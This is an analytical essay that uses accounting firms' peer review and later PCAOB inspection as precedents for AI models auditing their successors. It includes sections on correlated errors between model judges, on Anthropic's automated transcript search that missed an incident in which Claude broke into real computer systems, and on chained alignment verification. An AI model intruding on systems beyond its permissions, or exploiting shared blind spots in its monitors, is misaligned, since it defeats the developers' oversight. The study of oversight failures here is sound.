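# Professions that certify their own members, as precedents for AI models auditing their successors

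## How professions check their own members, and how AI models come to check their successors

Insider certification means that members of a group decide whether other members' work or fitness is acceptable. Most established professions use it in some form. Doctors sit on the boards that license doctors, scientists referee one another's papers, and American accounting firms reviewed one another's quality controls for a quarter of a century. More recently, companies that develop artificial intelligence have started doing something similar. They release models in successive generations, and they increasingly use one generation to test, grade and help train the next.

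Professions have long checked their own members, sometimes badly, while AI developers have only recently begun using models to check their successors. Whether the professions' experience is a useful guide for AI depends on why they came to judge themselves and what goes wrong when they do.

### Why outsiders leave the judging to insiders

The usual reason for letting professions check their own members is that outsiders cannot tell good work from bad. The economist Kenneth Arrow explained why this is true of medicine in *Uncertainty and Medical Care* (1963). Patients cannot test an operation before buying it, because in medical care the product and the act of producing it are the same. They also learn little from experience, since few people have the same severe illness often enough, and recovery is unpredictable even under good care. Arrow observed that many buyers of manufactured goods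 don't know how the goods are made, but they usually know nearly as well as the maker what the goods will do for them. Patients know much less than their doctors about what a treatment will do, and both are aware of this.

A patient would have to learn medicine to check a doctor's work, and so, in Arrow's words, "cannot completely enforce standards of care". Patients rely instead on a general belief in doctors' ability, which society supports with licences and entry requirements. Arrow noted in a footnote, crediting a colleague, that patients can buy some protection by paying for further opinions. But those opinions come from other doctors, so the protection is only as good as the doctors' independence from one another. In another footnote, Arrow suggested that at some point in the past doctors may not have known much more than their patients, and that the arrangement required only that both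 sides believe they did. Public trust in a profession is therefore weak evidence that its judgements are sound.

*Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997), a survey of the legal and economic literature, explains why a legislature might hand its powers to a self-regulatory agency, a body whose members wholly or mainly represent the people it regulates. Insiders already know the work, so they can write and revise standards cheaply. They can also monitor one another at lower cost, partly because they trust one another. The profession pays for the agency, whereas taxpayers would pay for a public one. Members also share a reputation, so one bad practitioner loses the others customers, which gives the agency a motive to enforce its rules.

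The same agency can use its powers to keep competitors out and prices up. Ogus quoted an earlier writer's view that "with self-regulation, regulatory capture is there from the outset", meaning that the regulator serves those it regulates. The evidence in the survey is more mixed. Researchers found that lawyers and dentists earned more than their training and responsibilities could explain, but the results for other medical professions were less conclusive. Studies of the advertising industry and commodity exchanges suggest that self-regulators there enforced their rules aggressively only when they saw a threat that government would step in.

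Arrow doubted that a wish for monopoly profits explained medical licensing, because he thought the public pressure behind it must have had deeper causes. The two accounts are compatible. Public ignorance creates a demand for certification, and whoever meets that demand gains valuable power, including power over who enters the profession. According to *The Position of the Soviet Physician*, an essay on a medical profession without autonomy, autonomous professionals claim that their work is too complex for outsiders to judge members' misdeeds or new entrants' qualifications, and they often control how many students medical schools admit.

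### What counts as an outside check

An outside check is either an assessment by a party that those being assessed do not choose, pay or train, or a test against evidence they do not control. Evidence can reveal a mistake without an examiner. A bridge's collapse can show that its design was unsound, however many engineers approved the drawings. Arrow described an ideal insurance scheme for medicine that would also rely on outcomes. Patients would in effect pay according to results, so they would have no reason to care how much more the doctor knew. No such scheme existed, so patients relied on trust in their doctors instead.

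Everyday labels for audits are looser than this definition. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of audit systems across American industries, describes the conventional scheme. A company conducts a first-party audit of its own products. A customer or other contractual partner conducts a second-party audit, or hires someone to do it. An ostensibly independent body conducts a third-party audit. When a company hires a consultancy to examine its software, the audit can carry the third-party label, but it is not an outside check by the definition above. Raji and colleagues pointed out that some people would also refuse to call such an audit external, because the company pays for it.

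The definition also excludes examiners trained by those they assess, because an examiner can check badly even without a bribe or any other motive to do so.

### Three ways in which insiders fail

A checker has a conflict of interest when they have a reason to approve the work that is unrelated to its quality. For example, an estate agent recommends a surveyor to someone buying a house. The agent earns a commission only if the sale goes through, so a surveyor who keeps finding rot will soon stop getting recommendations. The surveyor can avoid finding rot without lying, by not looking under the carpet.

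A shared blind spot is a kind of error that both the checker and the one being checked tend to miss because they share training, methods or data. For example, two pupils learn the same wrong rule for dividing fractions from the same teacher. They compare homework, find that their answers agree, and hand it in with confidence. Both want correct answers, and neither gains by approving the other's mistakes.

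The remaining failure develops more slowly. Checkers pick or train successors who resemble them, so a fault in one generation becomes the standard for judging the next. For example, a head cook who oversalts trains the apprentices, promotes the one whose food tastes right to the cook, and retires. After two or three such rounds, nobody in the kitchen finds the soup too salty, and a newcomer who did would seem to have a bad palate. Choosing successors this way creates shared blind spots and removes the people most likely to notice them.

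Changing who pays fixes only the conflict of interest. If the buyer finds and hires the surveyor, the surveyor no longer has a reason to overlook rot, but no payment scheme would correct an examiner's blind spots. Raji and colleagues reported an example from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency that regularly tested commercial face-recognition systems. For years the agency did not measure how error rates varied between demographic groups, so it missed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. The agency had no client to please, yet it began measuring these differences only after an advocacy group, the Algorithmic Justice League, published its own audit. An outside examiner helps with blind spots only if the examiner also brings a different method or different data.

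### What a second reviewer is worth

A second reviewer helps less if they share the first reviewer's blind spots. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of the serious faults in the work they check. If their misses are independent, meaning that the second reviewer is no more likely to miss a fault because the first missed it, then 4% of the faults (20% of 20%) get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, 20% get through, the same as with one reviewer.

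Real pairs fall somewhere between. Write m for the share of faults that each reviewer misses and r for the correlation between their misses, which runs from 0 for independent reviewers to 1 for identical ones. The share that both miss is

m² + r·m(1−m).

If two reviewers each miss a fraction m of the faults and their misses are independent, both miss m² of them. If the misses have correlation r, their covariance adds r·m(1−m), because each miss is a yes-or-no event with variance m(1−m). With m at 0.2 and r at 0.5, the sum is 0.04 + 0.08, so 12% of the faults remain.

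| Correlation r | Faults that both miss | Chance that the second reviewer misses a fault the first has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 80% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

The more skilled the reviewers are, the more of the remaining risk comes from what they have in common. If two reviewers each miss 5% of faults, together they would miss 0.25% if their errors were independent, but about 2.6%, ten times as much, if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. The same correlation only tripled the figure for the weaker pair.

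Adding reviewers may not help much either. Reviewers' misses would have a correlation of 0.5 if, for example, everyone with a certain training missed the same one fault in nine, and each reviewer independently missed a tenth of the rest. Each reviewer would then miss 20% of faults, and a pair would miss 12%, as before. A third reviewer would lower the figure to 11.2%, but no number of extra reviewers with that training could lower it below 11.1%. Three reviewers who each missed 20% independently would together miss 0.8%.

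The correlation does not show in the reviewers' own results. Suppose the work contains 100 faults and r is 0.5. Each reviewer finds 80, and 72 of these are the same faults, so together they find 88. Someone who assumed the reviewers were independent would see that the second caught 72 of the first one's 80, or nine in ten, and conclude that the second presumably catches nine in ten of all faults. Since the second reviewer found 80, they would estimate about 89 faults in total and only one undetected, when in fact twelve are. To discover the other eleven, somebody has to get a list of faults from elsewhere, for instance by planting some on purpose or waiting for the work to fail in use.

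### One model generation checks the next

A developer training a new model can have its current model write tests for the new one, such as simulated jobs in which an assistant has an opportunity to cheat. Staff run the new model through the tests and pass the transcripts to a model judge, an AI model that grades another model's output or searches it for faults. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes one part of Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states went through each transcript and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. The current model can also write the examples from which its successor learns. Anthropic has described heavy internal use of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, for coding and data generation. People cannot read all of this material. When Anthropic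 looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests, it had roughly 141,000 transcripts to scan and gave the search to AI agents. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff discovered while assembling material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing set contained a fourth incident, in addition to the three already disclosed.

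Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, cites experience with earlier Anthropic models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment, meaning aims at odds with those the developer intended, is unlikely in the newer ones. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a plan that extends this practice into a chain. Agent 0 supplies the evidence that Agent 1 is not pursuing a hidden objective, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on, with people delegating more of the work at each step. Leaving deliberate sabotage aside, the paper describes what could go wrong with honest agents. In an example similar to the two-reviewer calculation, Agent N writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that Agent N+1 is safe.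 Anyone who treats the ten as independent will conclude that the danger is small. But if all ten rest on the same unproven assumption about how such models behave, the danger is much larger, even though each paper may be correct within its stated uncertainty.

Human review does not straightforwardly supply the missing independence. Developers train models partly on human approval, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that this concentrates a model's remaining errors among those that people fail to catch. If so, the training itself makes a human reviewer's misses correlate with the model's. Agents may also make mistakes unlike any that a human colleague would make, and may eventually rely on arguments that no human can follow. This reasoning is from first principles, without a measured value of r, and experiments are needed to show how far present models share errors. Its direction is still hard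 to fault, because shared weights and training data tie two models together more closely than a common schooling ties two doctors.

Bowkis and colleagues worry little about bad judgement in most of science, because later experiments tend to expose it. They doubt that AI safety can rely on this correction, since a developer who wrongly judges a model safe may find out only after releasing it. How errors have come to light in fields where insiders did the certifying is therefore important.

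Five of those fields have left enough of a record to examine: accounting firms that reviewed one another, agencies that rated bonds, scientists who refereed papers, authors who passed on claims by citing them, and doctors who licensed and disciplined doctors. In *Auditing of AI*, a review of the subject, Mökander (2023) warned that the analogy between financial audits and AI audits is useful but "only goes so far", because analogies can carry unexamined assumptions from one domain into another. Comparing the particulars of each case guards against this. Who chose the checker bears on conflicts of interest and on whether successors end up thinking like their predecessors. What the checker could see limits what even an honest and capable one could have found. It also matters whether the checkers themselves, a rival, a journalist or a collapse exposed the error, and whether an outside check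 or another set of insiders replaced the arrangement.

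## American accounting firms reviewing one another, 1977 to 2002

A company that sells shares to the public must publish accounts showing what it earned, owns and owes. Its managers prepare these accounts and often gain from flattering figures, so American law has required since the 1930s that an independent accountant audit them. The auditor tests the company's records and controls, then gives an opinion on whether the accounts present its finances fairly under accepted accounting rules. The opinion is not a guarantee, and investors cannot see how much work went into it, so they are in much the same position as Arrow's patients. The auditor also has a conflict of interest, because the company pays for the audit and can hire someone else the next year.

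### How the scheme worked

Accounting firms began reviewing one another to head off a law. In the 1970s the Penn Central railroad went bankrupt, and Congress learned that several companies had bribed foreign officials and hidden the bribes from their auditors. A Senate subcommittee held hearings in 1977 on whether the government should regulate auditors more closely. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's trade association, responded with a voluntary peer review programme. It designed the programme in consultation with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market.

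The main element was peer review. Every three years, a firm that audited listed companies had to hire another accounting firm to examine its quality controls, the rules and routines it used to train staff, supervise audits and catch mistakes. The reviewers read the firm's manuals, interviewed its staff and went through the files of a sample of audits. They then issued an unmodified (clean), modified or adverse report, and could attach a letter of comments about particular weaknesses. A committee of the profession considered each report, could demand corrections, and placed the reports it accepted in a public file. According to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002), about 1,200 firms took part, which together audited some 17,000 public companies.

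Accountants filled nearly every role in the review programme. Its committees consisted entirely of volunteers who were certified public accountants and members of the Institute, according to *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a study by the General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress. Only firms that had received a clean report themselves could review others.

The Public Oversight Board, which oversaw the firms' reviews of one another, had five part-time members, most of them from outside the profession, and a small professional staff. The staff looked at every review, though for many small firms they read only the report and a selection of the working papers. The Board chose its own members, but its money came from the dues of the firms it oversaw, so it fell short of an outside check.

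John Burton, who had been the SEC's chief accountant when the programme began, told a House committee in 1978 that peer review was "likely to be seen as a process of mutual back scratching". He also doubted that a part-time board could replace regulation by law. Charles Bowsher, the Board's last chairman, repeated both warnings to the Senate in March 2002 and said that events had confirmed them.

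An unmodified report also meant less than investors may have thought. Reviewers had reasonable assurance that the firm's system would produce sound audits, but the report gave no assurance about any single audit. The GAO reported that a panel that examined the profession in 2000 thought the quality control standards were so general that firms with weaker practices could still pass.

### Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen

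Arthur Andersen was the smallest of the "Big Five", the firms that audited most large American companies. When its turn for review came in 2001, Deloitte & Touche reviewed it, having also done so in 1998 and reported no problems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*, Deloitte examined 240 Andersen audits from the year ending August 31, 2001.

In November, less than a week before the closing meeting at which Deloitte was to present its findings to Andersen's management, the energy trader Enron, one of Andersen's largest clients, announced that it would restate its audited accounts from 1997 to 2000 and its accounts for the first two quarters of 2001. Plaintiffs soon sued Andersen, alleging deficient audits.

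Deloitte decided to do more work before giving its verdict, and Andersen also asked it to. The reviewers examined a sample of audits at Andersen's Houston office, which was mainly responsible for the Enron audit and which they had not originally selected. They also checked Andersen's policies, training and guidance on the subjects behind the restatement. These included special purpose entities, which are separate companies that a business can use to keep debts off its own accounts, and dealings with related parties, such as a company's own executives. They then looked at how Andersen's auditors had handled these subjects in a sample of audits from Houston and three other offices.

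The reviewers did not examine the Enron audit itself. The programme's standards typically excluded any audit that was the subject of a pending lawsuit, and the lawsuits over Enron had already begun.

The Public Oversight Board's staff spent about 700 hours overseeing Deloitte's review of Andersen, roughly four months' work for one person. They read Deloitte's plans and working papers, visited most of the offices under review while the reviewers were there, and attended the closing meetings with Andersen's senior management and with the Houston office. They analysed the findings and agreed with Deloitte's decision to issue an unmodified report, by which time Enron had filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

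Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reported that Deloitte found poor documentation of some procedures, weaknesses in communication with clients' audit committees, and shortcomings in the letters in which a client's management vouches for what it has told the auditor. An investor could not have learned from these faults that a major client's accounts had been wrong for four years. Andersen announced that it had passed the most extensive peer review in its history.

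Much of the trouble came from a rule that excluded audits under litigation from review. An auditor's worst work is the most likely to end in court, so the rule removed the most revealing cases from the sample, often just as they came to light. Enron was probably not the only Andersen audit excluded. The Los Angeles Business Journal reported that Andersen had already settled claims that year over its audits of two other companies, Waste Management for $75 million and Sunbeam for $110 million. The rule was understandable, because the profession had no legal power to keep its investigators' findings confidential and plaintiffs could have used them. But it meant that even honest and capable reviewers could assess only Andersen's work for clients whose audits were not in litigation.

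A separate body, the Quality Control Inquiry Committee, was supposed to fill the gap by looking into alleged audit failures. It relied mostly on public documents and on conversations with staff of the firm who had not worked on the audit. It did not interview the people who had carried out the audit, and it only occasionally read their working papers. In the spring of 2002, when the Board wrote its last report, the committee was still planning to meet Andersen about Enron.

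In August 2001, months before the reviewers finished, an Enron executive, Sherron Watkins, sent the company's chairman a six-page warning about its accounts. Eli Mason, a former president of the New York State Society of CPAs, quoted from it in Accounting Today's *Peer review*. Watkins imagined a reader replying that things could not be so bad, because "surely" Andersen would not let the company get away with it.

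### Who reviewed whom

Ernst & Young and McGladrey & Pullen, a national firm outside the Big Five, had their reviews in the same cycle as Andersen.

| Firm under review | Reviewer | Cycle | Hours of Board oversight | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Andersen | Deloitte & Touche | 2001–02 | about 700 | Unmodified |
| Ernst & Young | KPMG | 2001–02 | over 400 | Unmodified |
| McGladrey & Pullen | Ernst & Young | 2001–02 | about 300 | Modified |

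PricewaterhouseCoopers had received an unmodified report in the previous cycle, and KPMG received one in December 2002.

Ernst & Young issued a modified report on McGladrey because some practices McGladrey had recently absorbed had not checked audits thoroughly enough before signing them. Some of those audits did not comply with professional standards as a result, though none involved a listed company or an insured bank. McGladrey, a smaller firm, thus got a worse report for its work on private clients than Andersen got in the month Enron went bankrupt. One modified report does not prove favouritism, and Ernst & Young may have found more wrong at McGladrey than Deloitte found at Andersen. Still, the contrast fits Burton's warning. With only five giant firms, each could expect another of them to review it within three years, and all five stood to lose if the public stopped trusting large auditors.

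There is more direct evidence that reviewers of the largest firms found faults and passed the firms anyway. The SEC commissioned a staff report on the peer review system under Arthur Levitt, its chairman until early 2001. According to CNN/Money's *SEC cut accounting report* (2002), which relayed a *Wall Street Journal* account, the staff found that reviews of the Big Five often turned up what they considered major mistakes, and that the final assessments often ignored them. The SEC never finished the report. A spokeswoman said it "just petered out" after Harvey Pitt became chairman in August 2001. Pitt had worked as a lawyer for all five firms and for the Institute, though nobody produced evidence that he cancelled the report.

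If the account of this draft is accurate, the reviewers had noticed the mistakes, so a shared blind spot cannot explain the clean reports. Either a conflict of interest or the loose standards could explain them. A firm with thousands of audits can get a fair number wrong and still have a system that gives "reasonable assurance" if nobody has set a limit on errors.

The large firms also shared habits that a reviewer from one of them would be unlikely to question. The Quality Control Inquiry Committee once considered a company that had greatly increased certain reserves by changing how it valued them. Its auditor treated this as a revised estimate, which required no special mention in the audit report. The committee suspected that it was a change of accounting method, which the auditor should have pointed out. When the committee surveyed the Big Five, only one said it would have mentioned the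 change. The other four may have been right, and the committee referred the question to the body that set auditing standards. But a reviewer from any of those four would probably have found nothing to report.

### How the firms weakened their overseer

The Board's troubles began with a scandal over share ownership. Auditors may not own shares in companies that their firm audits, because they would then profit from flattering accounts. In January 1999 the SEC settled a case against PricewaterhouseCoopers over breaches of the independence rules. The SEC ordered the firm to spend $2.5 million on educating its auditors and to submit to a review by an outside lawyer, as CNNfn's *SEC hits Pricewaterhouse* (2000) reported. A year later the SEC announced that the review had found more than 8,000 violations.

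The number overstates how serious the infractions were. Levitt himself had called the vast majority of them minor and inadvertent, according to a letter defending the firm, *Critical of Special Report* (Journal of Accountancy, 2000). But they broke a rule that the firm was supposed to enforce on its own staff, and they were counted only because the SEC ordered an investigation. The firm's peer review later in 2000 ended in an unmodified report.

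In December 1999, shortly before the announcement, the SEC's chief accountant had asked the Board to examine whether other firms were complying with the same rules. The Board agreed and began preparing special reviews. On 3 May 2000 the section of the Institute that collected the firms' dues told the Board it would not pay for them. Melvin Laird, a former Secretary of Defense and the Board's longest-serving member, called this "the worst incident in my 17 years".

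The SEC and the Big Five then agreed on a narrower programme. According to the Journal of Accountancy, firms would review themselves with independent lawyers overseeing them, and violations they reported within a set period could qualify for an amnesty. The Board was to carry out limited reviews of the firms' controls. It asked the firms for documents in July 2001 but still had not obtained them by mid-January 2002, and the two sides could not agree on terms of confidentiality. Staff completed the work only after the Board had ceased to exist. Their *Report on the Independence Quality Control Systems of the Four Reviewed Firms* set out deficiencies in the firms' systems, along with the firms' responses.

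The firms and the Institute also resisted changes to the Board's powers. The Board wanted a formal charter to protect its independence, and negotiations lasted from December 1999 to February 2001. The charter gave the Board oversight of auditing standards, but it also capped its annual budget, which previously had no ceiling, at $5.2 million. The Board could request more, but only from the people it oversaw. The SEC's chief accountant at the time told the GAO that Levitt had accepted the cap to get the largest firms to sign.

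Another proposal was that reviewers treat the Board, rather than the firm under review, as their primary client. It came from the Panel on Audit Effectiveness (2000), which the Board had appointed at Levitt's request. The Panel hoped that reviewers would then involve the Board from the start and keep the public's interest in mind. The profession's Peer Review Committee refused, on the grounds that it, not the Board, ran the programme. It agreed only to have reports addressed to itself as well as to the reviewed firm. In some reviews of the largest firms the following year, the reviewers discussed draft reports with the firm before showing them to the Board.

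The Panel had close ties to the auditing profession. Its chairman had once headed Price Waterhouse, the eight large firms paid for its study, and its staff were retired partners of such firms. Fifteen months before Enron collapsed, the Panel concluded that the profession and its audits were "fundamentally sound". The profession still rejected its proposal about the client.

Some Board members also had ties to the firms. Bowsher had been a partner at Arthur Andersen from 1971 to 1981, and was chairman when the Board's staff endorsed Andersen's clean report. Donald Kirk, the vice chairman, had been a partner at Price Waterhouse from 1967 to 1973, and was the Board's liaison on the review of its successor, PricewaterhouseCoopers. The other three members in 2001 came from business and law. Both former partners had left their firms decades earlier, and Bowsher later became one of the programme's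 harshest critics, so it would be unfair to infer that they protected old colleagues. Their careers matter more because they suggest that the programme looked to the large firms for expertise, and people who learn auditing at a large firm may regard its methods as normal for the rest of their lives.

On 17 January 2002, Pitt announced a plan for a new regulator, which the SEC had worked out in private talks with the Institute and the Big Five. The Board had asked to take part, and the Institute had promised it a say, but the Board learned the details only on the day of the announcement. Three days later, its members voted unanimously to disband. They compared the decision to an auditor resigning from a client over a fundamental disagreement, and said that continuing would mislead the public into thinking somebody was overseeing the profession. The Board closed on 1 May.

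### The case for the reviews

In the same testimony that called for replacing the system, Bowsher said that recommendations from the early reviews had led to substantive improvements in quality controls at firms large and small. This is plausible, because many small firms had never had an expert look at their work, and an expert could point out problems that were easy to fix. In a pilot scheme that Mason had set up in New York in the early 1970s, several dozen accountants, mostly from smaller firms, volunteered for reviews that offered them only advice.

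The Peer Review Committee also made demands of firms that did badly. Between 1978 and mid-2001 it required 476 times that someone oversee a firm's internal monitoring, and 137 times that a firm hire an outside consultant, for instance to check accounts before the firm signed them. It also ordered 55 early repeat reviews. In December 2001 a hearing panel voted to expel a firm that had received an adverse report and then failed to make the changes it had promised. These actions were few for more than two decades and over a thousand firms, but they would not have happened if the reviews had been purely an exchange of favors.

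Economists later tested whether the reports were informative. *The Credibility of Self-Regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) found that accounting firms tended to gain clients after a clean report and lose them after a modified or adverse one. This shows that clients found the reports credible, but not that the reports were correct. *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?* (Casterella, Jensen and Knechel, 2009) tested correctness more directly. It used records from an insurer of local and regional accounting firms and found that faults noted in peer reviews helped to predict malpractice claims. This is the best support the programme has, because the reviewers did not control the claims.

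Both studies mostly cover smaller firms because there were only a handful of giant ones. Their findings are consistent with a programme that worked tolerably well when reviewers had little to fear from the firm they reviewed, and badly when the largest firms reviewed one another. McGladrey's modified report also fits this reading.

In 1996 the GAO concluded that most firms auditing public companies had effective quality controls, but it based this on statistics of peer review results, so using its conclusion as evidence that the peer review programme worked is circular. If reviewers were too lenient, the statistics would have looked just as good. The SEC's staff had been able to inspect the reviewers' files since 1982. In some earlier years the SEC had published its own judgement of whether the process was effective, but its annual reports for 2000 and 2001 did not include one.

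### Bankruptcy, prosecution and a new law

After Enron's collapse, the Big Five issued a joint statement promising better disclosure. According to Accountancy Age's *Big Five stand up to critics*, they insisted that self-regulation was still the best policy for investors and the profession. That position did not last the winter. On 10 January 2002, Andersen revealed that its staff had destroyed Enron documents, and CNN/Money's *Who audits whom?* (2002) soon listed which of the Big Five audited the most widely held companies.

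The government prosecuted Andersen, and in June 2002 a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. The Los Angeles Times' *Company Fading From Big 5 Picture* (2002) described an industry already consolidating into a Big Four. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after Andersen had stopped auditing. The charge concerned destroying documents, so neither the conviction nor its reversal settled how good the firm's audits had been.

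Congress meanwhile took up the question it had left to the profession in 1977. The Senate Banking Committee held ten hearings, and many of the critics who testified had once run the system. Harold Williams, who had chaired the SEC when the programme was taking shape, now called peer review "too incestuous". The Board's members proposed that firms auditing more than 100 public companies should no longer review one another. Instead, full-time employees of a new independent body would inspect these firms every year and could examine any audit. Smaller firms could go on reviewing one another, but the new body would choose the reviewer, pay for the review and receive the report.

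The Senate Banking Committee approved a bill on 18 June by 17 votes to 4. The committee's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002) explained that several witnesses had stressed that inspections must no longer be left to one accounting firm's review of another. A week after the vote, WorldCom, a telecommunications company that Andersen had also audited, disclosed that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, and most of the remaining opposition disappeared. President Bush signed the resulting Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July 2002. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which had its own inspectors and funding that the firms could not withhold. The Act covered only audits of public companies, and accounting firms still review one another's work for private clients.

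The old programme continued for a few months while the new one was being set up. In December 2002 KPMG received an unmodified report, although, as Accounting Today pointed out, it had audited Xerox, by then the subject of an accounting scandal. The PCAOB's staff carried out their first, limited inspections of the four remaining big firms in 2003. According to *Board Releases Reports on 2003 Limited Inspections of Big Four Accounting Firms* (2004), they found significant accounting and auditing problems that the firms had missed, and had concerns about quality controls at all four.

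## Public inspection of American auditors since 2003

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) took over the inspection of auditors from accounting firms, which had inspected one another until Enron collapsed. It is a non-profit corporation with five full-time board members, whom the SEC appoints. The SEC also approves the board's budget and rules, and has been able to dismiss its members at will since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010. Most of the board's funding comes from a fee that public companies and stockbrokers must pay by law.

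The firms therefore neither choose nor pay their inspectors, but they train many of them. Like the old scheme, the PCAOB draws much of its expertise from the large firms. The law limits this influence on the board itself, where exactly two of the five members must be, or have been, certified public accountants.

### What the inspectors see and what they publish

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. In 2025, PCAOB staff examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*).

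PCAOB inspectors choose which audits to review, and they mostly choose risky ones. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), they reviewed 64 of Deloitte's audits. They chose 48 for risk, for example because they thought the accounts were more likely to contain a serious error. They chose 12 at random and 4 for a team that studies particular topics, such as audit work that firms send to offshore centres. They reviewed only part of each audit, usually a difficult part. A deficiency rate therefore doesn't estimate how many of a firm's audits are unsound, because it covers mostly risky audits and usually their difficult parts. The PCAOB also warns that the rates are not necessarily comparable between firms or over time.

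The random picks could give an unbiased estimate of the whole firm's deficiency rate, but there are too few of them. Inspectors picked 24 Deloitte audits at random in 2024 and 2025 and found none of them deficient. All the deficient audits they found at Deloitte in those years were ones they had picked for risk. Even if one in ten of Deloitte's audits were deficient, a random sample of 24 would include no deficient ones about 8% of the time.

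The rates count Part I.A deficiencies, named after the part of the report that lists them. Such a deficiency means that the auditor signed its opinion without sufficient evidence. One of Deloitte's three deficient audits in 2025 was of a consumer goods company. The auditors had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that some of the company's business units used to record revenue, and they had checked too small a sample for one unit.

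The company's revenue figure may still have been right. Inspectors often can't tell, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but have no direct access to its books or managers. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), a statement from the profession's advocacy group, pointed out that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led to a restatement of the client's accounts. That may mean that most deficiencies are harmless, or that inspectors seldom discover errors in books they can't examine directly.

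Congress made much of what the inspectors find confidential. The reports identify the audited companies only by labels such as "Issuer A" and "Issuer B". Criticisms of a firm's quality controls go into Part II, which stays secret unless the firm fails to address them to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months. The law also shields inspection records from plaintiffs. Inspectors may open the file of any audit, including audits in litigation, which the old scheme excluded.

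### Three studies of whether inspection worked

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) measures how much share prices move when earnings differ from forecasts by a given amount. When a company reports earnings above forecasts, its share price should rise more if investors believe the figure than if they doubt it. Inspection began at different times for different companies, depending on who audited them and when their financial year ended, so the researchers could compare companies whose audits had come under the new regime with companies whose audits had not. Prices reacted more strongly to earnings news once inspection had begun, and trading around the filing of annual reports also increased.

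The staggered start is important because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made many other changes in the same years. For example, it made chief executives vouch personally for their companies' accounts, which could also have raised investors' confidence. The comparison largely separates the effect of inspection from the effects of such changes. But the study measured investors' trust, which can be misplaced, as it was with Enron's accounts.

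Gunny and Zhang, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* (2013), tested whether the reports distinguished good auditors from bad ones. They looked for signs of weak auditing in the clients' accounts, such as unusually large accruals, which are amounts a company books before any cash changes hands. Managers who want to inflate profits often do it through accruals. Bad inspection reports were associated with such signs, but the overall opinions from the firms' reviews of one another were not. Nearly all of those opinions were clean, so they could hardly have distinguished good auditors from bad ones. This is compatible with the earlier finding that faults noted in those reviews helped to predict malpractice claims, because the useful information was in the detailed comments rather than the overall opinions.

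In *Auditing the Auditors* (2010), Lennox and Pittman concluded that less was known about the quality of audit firms under the PCAOB than under the old scheme. Firms had gained or lost clients in response to the old scheme's reports, but Lennox and Pittman found no such response to the PCAOB's. The PCAOB gives no overall verdict on a firm and withholds its criticisms of quality controls, both of which the old reports had included.

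All three findings can be true, because inspection can improve audits without helping anyone choose an auditor. An auditor who may have to show the file to an inspector next year has a reason to gather more evidence, whether or not the public ever reads the report. A company choosing an auditor gets a list of faults from a handful of risky audits, with the names removed and no grade. Researchers can find a pattern by comparing many such reports, but a client reading two or three probably can't. Client departures are also an imperfect measure of what people know, because a company that discovers its auditor is lax may be happy to stay.

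### How KPMG learned which audits the inspectors would open

Inspection works partly because a firm that doesn't know which files inspectors will ask for has to get all of them in order. In the mid-2010s, KPMG was under pressure to improve its poor inspection results. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, who had helped run the PCAOB's inspections of KPMG. Sweet brought confidential documents, including a list of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to review that year, and shared the information with senior people at the firm.

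Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB employee hoping for a job at KPMG, passed further lists to the firm in 2016 and 2017 through Cynthia Holder, a former inspector whom KPMG had already hired. KPMG staff used the 2016 list to review again audits on which the firm had already given its opinion, and in some cases revised the working papers before the inspectors arrived.

The PCAOB had not discovered the leak when someone inside KPMG reported it in early 2017. The firm then told the regulators and dismissed those involved. Federal prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. In June 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle with the SEC, which had also found that KPMG auditors cheated on internal training exams.

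The law had stopped accounting firms from choosing or paying their overseer, but they could still hire its staff. An inspector who expects to work for a firm one day has a conflict of interest much like that of a reviewer from a rival firm. In this case the conflict also damaged the evidence, because inspectors who opened the revised files were no longer looking at a sample of KPMG's ordinary work. If the revisions were good, the inspectors would have seen only a better result.

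### Deficiency rates from 2020 to 2025

The rates up to 2024 come from Ho (2025), *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, and those for 2025 come from Jha. The Big Four are Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). Together they audit companies that make up about 80% of the American stock market by value.

| Inspection year | Big Four | All inspected firms |
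|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | 29% |
| 2021 | 16% | 34% |
| 2022 | 26% | 40% |
| 2023 | 26% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 39% |
| 2025 | 8% | 23% |

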